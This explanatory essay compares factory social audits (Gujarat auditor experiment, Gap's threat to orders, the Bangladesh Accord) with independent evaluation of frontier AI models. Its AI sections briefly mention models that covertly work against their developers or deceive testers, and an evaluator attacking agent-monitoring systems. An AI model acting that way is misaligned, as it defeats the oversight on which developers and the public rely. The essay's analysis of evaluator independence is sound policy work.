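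| Discovery is unlikely, but the buyer pays half the cost | $50,000 | 0.3 | $200,000 | $0 | $60,000 | Yes |

Suppose a repair costs a supplier $100,000 and its only benefit is avoiding a possible $200,000 loss. The supplier is better off repairing if p, the chance of that loss without the repair, is above 0.5. More auditing helps if it raises p above 0.5. If the buyer usually does nothing about what auditors find, p stays below 0.5 even when auditors find every problem.

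Suppliers can also hide the problem. If spending $5,000 on a consultant and some new records cuts the chance of discovery from 0.6 to 0.2, hiding costs 5,000 + 0.2 × 200,000 = $45,000 on average, much less than the repair. The potential loss would have to exceed $475,000 before repairing became cheaper than hiding. The main reason to be careful about simply making penalties harsher is that a bigger penalty also makes it worth spending more on concealment.

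The formula also doesn't apply to an owner who can't borrow enough for the staircase. If the staircase costs $100,000 and the owner can raise only $40,000, the owner can't build it however large pL is, and a threat to cancel orders may just close the factory.

Researchers disagree about B, at least when it comes to orders. Distelhorst and Locke's *Does Compliance Pay?* found that exporters in 36 countries received more orders on average after improving their compliance, unlike the suppliers of Factory 2's customer. Amengual and colleagues also cite a survey in which Vietnamese exporters were more willing to invest in labor compliance to win customers that paid higher markups. B can even be negative. Amengual and colleagues mention factories in Indonesia that allowed workers to form unions, then failed to keep their foreign customers and closed. *Cooperation and Punishment* (Amengual and Distelhorst,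 2020), a later study at the clothing company Gap, supports the view that incentives matter.

The formula leaves out a lot, including managers who repair a dangerous staircase because they don't want anyone to die on it. Harm to workers affects the result only if the supplier also loses something. Factory 2 fixed its violations without getting more orders, perhaps because its managers found the brand's staff persuasive or knew that the brand sometimes dropped factories with poor records.

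### Which suppliers improved

Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, tested which conditions are associated with real improvement. They used 8,677 audits by one large auditing company at 4,940 suppliers in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, and compared each audit with the previous one at the same supplier. On average, violations fell 22 percent, from 7.2 to 5.6.

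Suppliers improved more where outsiders were more likely to expose them. The researchers measured this risk by combining a country's press freedom with its number of nongovernmental organizations per million people. Where the measure was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between Vietnam and the Philippines, suppliers improved by about 33 percent instead of 22. In the formula, a free press and active campaigners plausibly raise both p and L.

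Strict labor law made no measurable difference, which is surprising because earlier studies had found that company self-regulation works best when government enforcement backs it. But the measure covered collective labor rights in each country's laws as of 2002, and is weak evidence of whether anyone enforced them.

Cooperation also seemed to help. Violations fell by 23 percent after audits that the supplier knew about in advance and by 19 percent after surprise audits. Hugill and colleagues take advance notice as a sign of trust, because auditors and brand managers told them that surprise visits make suppliers feel policed. Suppliers can use the notice to hide violations, but this should make the measured drop smaller, because fewer recorded violations would be left to remove by the second audit. The researchers also accounted for whether the second audit was announced. A more serious doubt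 is that buyers who announce their audits may also help their suppliers in other ways, which could explain the difference. The difference is also small, and it became less certain when the researchers excluded unusually short and long gaps between audits.

Suppliers improved slightly more, by about 25 percent, when the best-trained member of the audit team had taken around 13 courses instead of the average 7, but only after announced audits. Training teaches auditors how to spot violations and what causes them, so a good auditor can probably suggest a cheaper or more lasting repair, and a supplier that doesn't feel under attack may be more willing to listen. In a revised version of the paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) added that suppliers improve more when their buyers are more sensitive to exposure.

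These are correlations in counts of reported violations, so some of the apparent improvement could reflect better concealment. The counts also exclude freedom of association, which auditors in different countries interpreted differently. The study is still good evidence against the view that codes and audits are only for show. Many companies adopted them to protect their reputations, and conditions in their suppliers' factories seem to have improved somewhat anyway, more in some places than in others.

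### Whether empty promises become real

Some scholars argue that even an insincere commitment can become real, because it gives other people something to demand. Bartley and Egels-Zandén (2016), in *Beyond Decoupling*, criticize "static and distant" accounts of decoupling on these grounds. Among the unionized clothing, textile and shoe factories they studied in Indonesia, those that supplied multinational companies with codes of conduct tended to have collective bargaining agreements that union representatives rated more highly. Their managers were also more likely to respond to grievances in good faith. Bartley and Egels-Zandén describe four ways in which workers can use a brand's code and monitoring as leverage. For example, a union can quote the code to a factory manager even if the brand wrote it for customers in Europe.

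All of these factories already had unions, and most garment factories don't. Without someone at the factory to insist on it, a code doesn't seem to become more effective over time. In Kuruvilla's study of Chinese suppliers, factories that had supplied a buyer for longer didn't have fewer violations. Cascale reports that scores for buyers' purchasing practices have been flat for several years, although a separate survey in its *Responsible Purchasing Practices Improving in Consumer Goods Supply Chains* (2026) shows some gains in partnerships between buyers and suppliers.

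Forcing companies to make the commitment doesn't necessarily help. Hugill and colleagues cite earlier research by Short and Toffel, outside supply chains, on firms that faced penalties unless they adopted an internal compliance program. The firms adopted the programs but didn't implement them properly, and their compliance did not improve. The threat gave them a reason to have a program, and having one costs less than making it work. Those who promote the rules may sometimes not expect much more. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) challenges the standard assumption that policymakers who promote a practice expect organizations to take it seriously.

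Companies can also withdraw a promise before anyone has used it, as some AI developers have done by weakening their safety commitments. A union, for example, can hold a manager to a company's code only while that code is in force.

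## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

The brand that bought from Factory 2 had thirteen violations on file because auditors had recorded them, which auditors don't always do. An auditing firm wants next year's contract, and if the factory it inspects is also its customer, reporting many violations can hurt its chances of getting one.

Suppliers pay for some social audits and buyers pay for others, so researchers can compare the two. Short and colleagues did so using nearly 17,000 audits that one of the world's largest auditing firms conducted at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid or when they had audited that supplier before. All-male teams and teams with less training or experience also reported fewer violations.

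Short and colleagues offer two explanations for the returning auditors. The first is that people look where they found problems last time, so a newcomer is more likely to notice something new. The second is that an auditor who keeps coming back gets to know the managers and may start to see things their way, and the managers may grow bold enough to apply pressure or offer a bribe. Earlier research similarly found that long relationships led government inspectors to give more benefit of the doubt and impose milder penalties.

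The result on training suggests that even honest auditors miss violations when they don't know where to look, and changing who pays them won't fix that. Managers at auditing firms told the researchers that auditors learn tricks of the trade from experience, such as how to tell that a factory uses child labor when no children are there that day. *Monitoring the Monitors*, Short, Toffel and Hugill's summary of an earlier draft, adds that auditors with more audit-specific training found more violations, while those with better educational credentials did not.

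These are all correlations, and nobody randomly assigned who would pay. Buyers may be more willing to pay for an audit when they already suspect a factory, in which case buyer-funded audits would find more violations even if every auditor were equally strict. A returning auditor might find fewer violations because the factory fixed the ones they found last time. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

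Other research supports the same conclusion, though. Short and colleagues cite studies in which auditors were more lenient when the client paid them, when they could sell the client other services, and when they faced more competition. Competition usually improves a service, but if clients want clean reports, it gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

The researchers conclude that auditors should not take payment from the organizations they audit, and that auditing firms should rotate their staff. Having the buyer pay instead only partly solves the problem, because a buyer that needs its shirts by March can want a clean report as much as the factory does, as the auditor in Myanmar found.

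### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

Ali Enterprises was a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. In August 2012, it obtained a certificate under SA8000, a respected nonprofit's standard for working conditions. Under SA8000, factories pay for their own certification. An Italian company, RINA, issued the certificate after a local subcontractor inspected the site.

A few weeks later, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them. Short and colleagues point out that these clearly violated the standard the factory had just passed. A Pakistani court ruled years later that the fire was arson, but the workers needed usable exits whatever the cause.

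One disaster can't show that who paid the auditor was to blame. Managers could have unlocked the doors for the inspection, or the inspectors could have been careless, whoever was paying. The case does show how much harm a false pass can do. A buyer with no information about a factory might send someone to look at the exits, but a fresh certificate gives it a reason not to.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

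The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required industrial plants with high pollution potential to have a private auditor inspect them every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this system for some plants and not others.

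The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been similar at the start, so a later difference between them is good evidence that the new system caused it.

The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
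2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a bad report couldn't cost them the plant's business.
3. Other technical staff went back to a random sample of the plants and took the same pollution readings again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the repeat checks.

Under the old system, auditors passed most plants that violated the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust in the air). They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of their readings were suspiciously just below the limit.

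Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Often the same auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to choosing more honest auditors.

The plants then polluted less, though nobody had tightened the limits or raised the fines. Average emissions fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest drop that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator received the audit reports and mainly punished extreme violators, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. Better audits would probably have achieved less if the reports had gone to someone who didn't act on them.

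The experiment tested the four changes as a bundle, so it can't tell us how much each contributed. A simple model shows why this matters. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

qF + E < dK,

where q is the chance that an honest bad report loses the client, F is the future income from that client, E is the extra cost of measuring properly, d is the chance that someone catches a false report, and K is what the auditor then loses. Suppose that q is 0.5, F is $10,000, E is $500 and K is $20,000. With few checks, d is 0.01, and with frequent checks it is 0.2. These figures are invented.

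| Arrangement | Cost of honesty (qF + E) | Expected cost of lying (dK) | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant chooses and pays, few checks | $5,500 | $200 | No |
| Random assignment and central payment, few checks | $500 | $200 | No |
| The plant chooses and pays, frequent checks | $5,500 | $4,000 | No |
| Random assignment and central payment, frequent checks | $500 | $4,000 | Yes |

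In this example, neither reform works alone. An auditor with nothing to lose from honesty may still skip the measurements to save $500, and frequent checks are not enough when the client is worth $10,000. If the client were worth $6,000, honesty would cost the auditor $3,500 and frequent checks would be enough on their own. Both versions of the example are consistent with what happened in Gujarat. The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, so comparing the two years gives some indication of its effect, but by then auditors had also learned that the repeat checks were real.

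Someone who copied only the central pool would therefore be going beyond the evidence. The repeat checks would also be harder to copy in a garment factory. A technician can remeasure a smokestack, but it's hard to establish through a second interview whether the first interviewer should have discovered harassment.

### Who pays for tests of AI models

AI developers do most of the reported testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper, traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about a model and its tests. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, an average of just over two per system card.

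The same few outside evaluators often test models from different developers, and developers fund some of the evaluators that test their models. Most of the remaining funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and this concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce. The funding data include only what evaluators and funders disclose.

Internal testing isn't necessarily worse, because a developer's own staff know the model best and can usually get more access than outside evaluators. But if they find a problem, their employer can decide whether anyone else hears about it. Philanthropic money removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but if several evaluators rely on the same donor, they could all lose their funding at once.

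The paper records who pays but doesn't measure whether payment changes the results. Short and colleagues could compare thousands of factory audits that used similar checklists. The 166 external AI evaluations are probably too few and too varied for a similar comparison.

Short and colleagues' advice on rotating auditors is also hard to follow in frontier model evaluation, because few teams can tell whether an AI model is deceiving its testers. A brand in Vietnam, by contrast, can replace its auditors with others who know the local labor law.

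### Four things a developer can withhold

An AI auditor can depend on the developer for money, access, future employment or permission to publish. An auditor that doesn't need one of these may still need the others.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by subsidizing their use of its models, though some decline, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company says that payment never depends on the results. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't address the more worrying risk that an assessor who reports unwelcome results could lose the next contract. Factory auditors face that risk even though their fees don't usually depend on the results either.

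Access to models may be worth more to an evaluator than the fee. An evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, and only a handful of companies have frontier models. If one of them stops cooperating, the evaluator loses a large share of the models it could test. In the formula above, F would include future access and what comes with it, such as influence, publications and donors who want to fund people with inside knowledge.

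Staff also move between evaluators and developers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026, describe such moves in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's oversight bodies. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, and a former evaluator may be unusually good at dealing with evaluators. But evaluators who hope for a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it.

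The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which an evaluator may not take certain jobs. A ban on joining a rival developer protects trade secrets but does nothing about an evaluator who hopes to work for the company being assessed. It might even make that company a more attractive employer by ruling out its rivals. OpenAI included cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures in the protocols it announced for its embedded assessors.

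Auditors depend on developers most explicitly when their contracts require permission to publish. In November 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under these agreements, testers may use their work in research publications only if OpenAI first reviews and approves each publication in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and the testers' own work product, and the terms of the agreement are also confidential.

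OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it has allowed METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular to publish their assessments. But when a contract requires a company's written approval, the company can block a report by not replying, and readers can't tell how many reports were never published.

### The September pledges

Two short visits in 2026 preceded the current arrangements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first as a pilot in March, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The second was in July and August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly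 access the relevant infrastructure data.

In September, as public concern about the break-in grew, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He presented them as a way to verify that developers follow their published safety practices. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

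Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement, which makes evaluators less dependent on the company if it can't easily end the arrangement. Unlike an evaluator on a six-week visit, one with a permanent place doesn't have to be invited back. However, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions of the work, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

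| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
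| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no fee; no publication of results on internal-only models |

These are much bigger commitments than the earlier visits. If all six of Apollo's staff work full time, they will spend about a hundred person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with three for METR's pilot at Anthropic.

The four relationships also differ in kind. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He points to a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a firm that a developer might still want to buy has a financial reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Helping OpenAI's researchers understand their models may be very useful,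 but the results shouldn't carry the same weight as those of an outside audit.

### What Apollo can publish

Of the four, Apollo's terms give the most detail about what happens to an unfavorable finding. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

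Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls an attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting such a rule. An employee speaking informally may be wrong or may know only part of the story, and Apollo would be publishing the mistake under its own name. But the rule also lets the company under assessment control which testimony about it is published. Suppose an employee says that nobody reviewed a monitor's alarms for a month, and the only written evidence is in a system that Apollo can't open. The public would learn about the alarms only if OpenAI confirmed the claim. Otherwise, it would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm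 something.

Visible gaps in a report put some pressure on the developer to fill them. Readers may assume the worst about what is missing, and a developer with nothing to hide would then prefer to disclose it. This works less well when the developer also has good reasons for secrecy, because readers can't tell whether it left something out for those reasons or to hide a problem.

A recent report on Anthropic had the same problem. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's model development. NPR credits the assessment with prompting concern in the field. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is plausible, though outsiders can't verify it. METR still published its overall estimate, but readers can't check it against the redacted evidence.

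### Critics and the companies' reasons

Several researchers think OpenAI's pilot breaks Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

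This compares badly with good practice in factories, where workers can speak to an auditor without the employer knowing who said what. An OpenAI engineer who has a serious concern but isn't on the list would have to tell the company before speaking to an assessor. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, which widens the range of people they can interview but doesn't make the conversations private.

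Before the pilot began, the three fired researchers wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. They also wrote that they believed they had stayed within the mandates of their jobs when they dealt with outsiders. After the November announcement, Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. His account deserves attention because he knows the arrangements from the inside, but it isn't conclusive because he has a grievance against the company.

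Their dismissal could affect evaluations whatever the reasons for it. Embedded assessors rely on employees to tell them which records exist and which tests gave strange results. If employees don't know how much contact with outsiders is acceptable, many will say less to be safe. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out clear rules.

Mowshowitz is less hostile. He thinks people should be glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily and with credible partners, but should also be clear that the access falls short of what Altman promised. This seems right. A six-week review with real but limited access improves on testing a finished model from outside, but it gives reviewers less access than an employee has.

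By early December, Apollo, one of the assessors, was complaining too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. OpenAI's announcement had divided Apollo's work into two stages, so part of the disagreement may be about what belongs in the first. But Apollo had planned to examine training, evaluations and internal use, and it can't assess all three by looking at one part of one model's training.

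OpenAI describes the access as deep. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said that assessors get some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims in question. A spokesperson said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restrictions address real security concerns. Some testers need models without safeguards, and a leaked one could do serious harm because it will answer dangerous questions. Assessors working on site may also come across trade secrets that competitors would pay well for. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, and limiting what they can take off site.

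These measures are also an argument for giving evaluators more access once they are inside. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can protect sensitive systems better in its own offices than when it shares them remotely. If evaluators have passed a security check and work on the company's devices in its building, security is a weaker reason to withhold a relevant document from them. It is still a decent reason not to open every Slack channel, since many of those conversations presumably have nothing to do with safety, but the company could open the channels where staff discuss monitoring and alarms.

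Developers may also worry that assessors will uncover something improper and expose them to lawsuits or embarrassment. This is understandable, but from the public's point of view it is a much worse reason for secrecy, because uncovering improper conduct is part of an assessor's job. Charnock and colleagues want developers to have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. They also want developers to grant any additional access an evaluator requests or give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

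### Are evaluators who take no fees independent?

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace, which Transluce needs for the work but can't keep as income. On fees alone, Transluce is in a better position than a social auditing firm whose client is the factory it audits.

Transluce still depends on OpenAI for almost everything else. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and it can request redactions. The two organizations intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while the terms of its second are still open.

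None of the four Gujarat reforms is in place. OpenAI chose the assessors, no central pool pays them, no second team routinely repeats their tests, and nobody rewards them for accuracy. Refusing a fee removes only one of the ways an unfavorable report could hurt an assessor. Pooled funding, which some people propose for AI evaluators, would do the same for evaluators that need the money, but the developer would still control access and permission to publish.

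Still, an auditor can depend on a company without giving in to it. Transluce was open about the limits of its access, and it will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. Apollo criticized OpenAI in public while its pilot was under way. METR published its report on Anthropic even though the company disliked having the evidence in public. A social auditor can often keep its customers happy for years without anyone noticing that it is lenient, but these organizations need other researchers and donors to believe them, which gives them a reason to be strict. Many of their staff also took the job because they worry about AI.

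This evidence has limits. Complaining about access is easier than publishing a damaging finding about a model, since the complaint also protects the evaluator if it later misses something. The public also sees only the evaluators that developers have given access. If developers avoided the strictest ones, the results would be too favorable even if every remaining evaluator were honest.

The early 2027 assessment will partly test whether OpenAI keeps working with an evaluator that criticizes it. It will have done so if Transluce publishes a harsh report and then gets the broader access that the two sides have discussed. Outsiders will learn little if Transluce gets that access after a mild report, because OpenAI's tests may have been good enough to justify one.

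## What got factories to make repairs?

Even an independent auditor can't force a factory to make repairs. In mid-2016, the clothing retailer Gap began warning suppliers with failed audits that they could lose its orders. It had audited its suppliers for years without that threat, so researchers could compare the two approaches.

### Failing grades at Gap

Auditors visited each of Gap's suppliers about once a year, for one or two days, and could record more than 700 kinds of violation. A computer deducted points for each violation, depending on how serious it was and whether earlier auditors had found it. Any factory that scored below a fixed threshold failed.

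Until mid-2016, when a factory got a failing grade, Gap's compliance staff contacted it more often, worked harder on its corrective action plan and explained how to deal with the causes of its violations. They rarely ended the relationship. Then, under new managers, the staff who placed Gap's orders began telling failing factories that they had to pass future audits or risk losing Gap's business. A factory usually got at least one more chance, and the compliance staff kept helping it.

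Simply comparing factories that failed with factories that passed would be misleading, because failing factories are worse to begin with and tend to score better next time by chance. Amengual and Distelhorst instead compared factories just below the pass mark with factories just above it. Suppose that the pass mark is 60. A factory that scores 59 is much like one that scores 61, and a single blocked exit on the day of the audit could decide which side it lands on. But only the factory with 59 gets a failing grade and everything that follows from it. The effect of failing is therefore

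expected next score just below the mark − expected next score just above the mark.

Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It is unreliable if factories can aim for a score just above the mark, which was hard at Gap. Auditors chose workers and pay records more or less at random, they didn't know the score until they got back to the office, and factories couldn't lobby to change it. Amengual and Distelhorst looked for a pile-up of scores just above the mark and found none. Factories on either side were also similar in most other respects, such as how much they sold to Gap.

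| Period | What a failing grade brought | Effect on the next score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Extra help | −1.2 points | −4.0 to 1.6 |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | Extra help | −2.2 points | −19.6 to 15.1 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019 | Extra help and a threat to orders | +11.6 points | 2.8 to 20.4 |

Once Gap made the threat, failing an audit raised a factory's next score by about 0.8 standard deviations and made it 22 percentage points more likely to pass. Gap changed its scoring in 2015, so points in the first row can't be compared directly with points in the others. But in standard deviations, even the top of the first row's range is only about 0.14, far below the later effect. The middle row is too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the later one, so the evidence that extra help didn't work on its own comes mainly from 2010–2014. Factories that passed also got corrective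 action plans, so the study doesn't show that all help is useless.

Amengual and Distelhorst looked separately at audits by Better Work, whose staff generally didn't know the details of Gap's grading, in case Gap's own auditors had become more generous to factories at risk of losing orders. The Better Work audits also showed no effect before the threat and a large one afterward, about 29 points, though the later estimate comes from only 38 audits and could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 53. The improvement didn't come from Gap dropping hopeless factories either, because those just below the mark were no more likely to leave after their first failure than those just above it.

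The threat worked best on suppliers with the most to lose. Among factories that had supplied Gap for at least six years, failing raised the next score by about 26 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 4 points for newer suppliers. Between 2010 and 2014, without the threat, failing had no measurable effect on either group, although advocates of cooperation had expected long relationships to help even then. The published version, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), also reports that suppliers facing more competition improved more.

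Gap often bought more than a third of a supplier's output, so a smaller buyer making the same threat would probably achieve less. The result also applies only to factories near the pass mark, and factories could pass without fixing everything. After Gap introduced the threat, factories that failed had an average of 22 violations, and auditors still found 16 at the next visit. The most serious violations fell proportionally more, from 0.8 to 0.2 per factory. Amengual and Distelhorst expect most suppliers to stop improving once they are safely above the mark, unless buyers raise it.

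### Rana Plaza and the Bangladesh Accord

Gap's new policy was partly a response to the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories. It collapsed on April 24, 2013, and killed 1,134 workers, according to Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. An engineer had seen cracks in the building the day before and warned that it was unsafe, but factory managers ordered people back to work.

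Within weeks, trade unions and mostly European clothing companies signed the Accord, the safety agreement whose engineers later inspected Multifabs. It gave the companies legal duties, which is unusual in factory auditing. They had to disclose their suppliers in Bangladesh, and the Accord sent engineers to inspect those suppliers' buildings for fire, electrical and structural hazards.

According to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016), after an inspection produced findings, the factory owner and the companies buying from the factory wrote a corrective action plan with deadlines and financing for the work. The Accord's chief safety inspector had to approve the plan. The Accord then published it with the inspection reports, and its engineers came back to check each repair.

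A factory that fell too far behind went through three stages:

1. The Accord notified it that it was not complying.
2. The companies buying from it sent a formal warning, and the Accord met with them and the factory to discuss what needed fixing, by when, and how to pay for it.
3. Every company in the Accord had to stop buying from all of that supplier's factories.

This addressed several weaknesses of ordinary audits. A supplier that refused to make repairs couldn't move to another customer in the group, and a sympathetic purchasing manager couldn't keep ordering from it. The talks about funding also made repairs more affordable for owners who couldn't otherwise have paid for them.

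The unions could also take a company to binding arbitration if it didn't meet its obligations. Two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two companies in 2016, alleging that the companies hadn't made their suppliers fix hazards on time or helped them pay for the repairs. Both companies settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. The arbitration clause bound buyers rather than factories, so it mainly kept buyers from neglecting their part of the work.

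### How much the factories repaired

The Bangladesh Accord distinguished repairs that a factory had reported from those that the Accord's own engineers had verified. The last row of the table comes from the Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017), and the other rows come from the previous year's report.

| Date | Total findings | Verified as fixed | Reported as fixed, not yet verified | Not yet fixed |
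|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | 54,432 | 4.7% | 17.7% | 77.6% |
| November 2015 | 95,293 | 20.8% | 28.8% | 50.4% |
| April 2017 | 126,560 | 64.2% | 10.3% | 25.5% |

The number of verified repairs rose from about 2,600 to about 81,000 in just over two years. Some of this increase came from engineers verifying repairs that factories had already made. The Accord was adding nearly 40 engineers to its team of 60 in late 2015, and it raised its target from 200 follow-up inspections a month to 500. But the share of findings that factories had not yet fixed also fell by two-thirds, while the total number of findings more than doubled.

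The total grew because buyers listed new factories and because engineers kept finding new problems. Some of these problems had appeared since the first inspection, and others involved things the first inspectors hadn't had time to check. By April 2017, findings from follow-up visits made up 30 percent of the total. A program that checked only the original list would have missed them.

The Accord's headline figure for April 2017 was 77 percent. This was an average across factories, and it counted repairs that nobody had verified but left out findings from follow-up visits. Engineers had verified 65 percent of the original findings. In their experience, about 23 percent of the repairs that factories reported turned out to be missing or inadequate. If the same share of the 9,180 original findings awaiting a check failed, the true figure would be

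(57,446 + 0.77 × 9,180) ÷ 88,664 ≈ 73 percent.

So the headline was slightly too high, though not badly so, because engineers had already checked most of the reported repairs.

Factories had reported or completed 89 percent of the original electrical repairs, 72 percent of the fire repairs and 58 percent of the structural ones. An electrician can fix a loose connection quickly, but strengthening a building often requires a detailed engineering assessment. The assessment takes about 45 days and then usually needs four to six rounds of review before construction can start. By April 2017, factories had submitted 1,279 assessments and the Accord had approved 578. Some owners were surely stalling, but many of the delays came from poor submissions, a shortage of experienced engineers and the approval process.

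Almost every factory missed a deadline. In April 2017, 1,360 factories were behind schedule, 39 were on track and 61 had completed all their original repairs. A single overdue repair put a factory behind schedule, so factories with that label varied widely. Of the 1,182 late factories in November 2015, 130 had fixed more than three-quarters of their findings and 239 had fixed less than a quarter. When nearly every factory is late, the deadlines were probably too optimistic, and an inspector can't tell from lateness alone which factories to worry about.

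By April 2017, the Accord had put 578 suppliers through its warning process. It had made its members cut off 71 of them, 192 had met its demands and returned to normal status, and 315 were still under warning. Suppliers had complied in 73 percent of the cases that had ended. This suggests that the threat worked, but the Accord had no comparison group, and some of the 192 might have made the repairs without a warning.

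Progress slowed after that. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* put the overall rate at 80 percent in late 2017 and said 120 factories had finished all their original repairs. An Accord spokesperson quoted in Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord admits major safety concerns remain* expected the vast majority of factories to finish by May 2018, when the five-year agreement was due to end. They didn't, and the companies and unions signed a second agreement to continue the work. During that agreement, Clean Clothes Campaign put the rate at 89 percent and warned that workers' lives were still at risk.

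### Disputes over the Accord

Clean Clothes Campaign credits the Accord with radically improving factory safety and contrasts it with the Bangladeshi government's own repair program. The campaign isn't neutral, since it signed the Accord as a witness. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the government, whose program covered factories that had no Accord customers and so couldn't be threatened with losing them.

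Critics often point to the same limit. NYU Stern (2017) estimated that the Accord and a similar American program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, together reached 3.2 million of the 5.1 million people working in export garment factories. The other 37 percent of workers got little from the programs, however well the programs worked. Many of the factories outside them were presumably subcontractors that didn't deal directly with a foreign brand.

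Several American retailers objected to the Accord because it gave unions a role and exposed buyers to binding arbitration. They instead formed the Alliance, which had 29 member companies and covered 600 to 700 factories. The Alliance could still suspend a factory from all its members' supplier lists, and did so 179 times.

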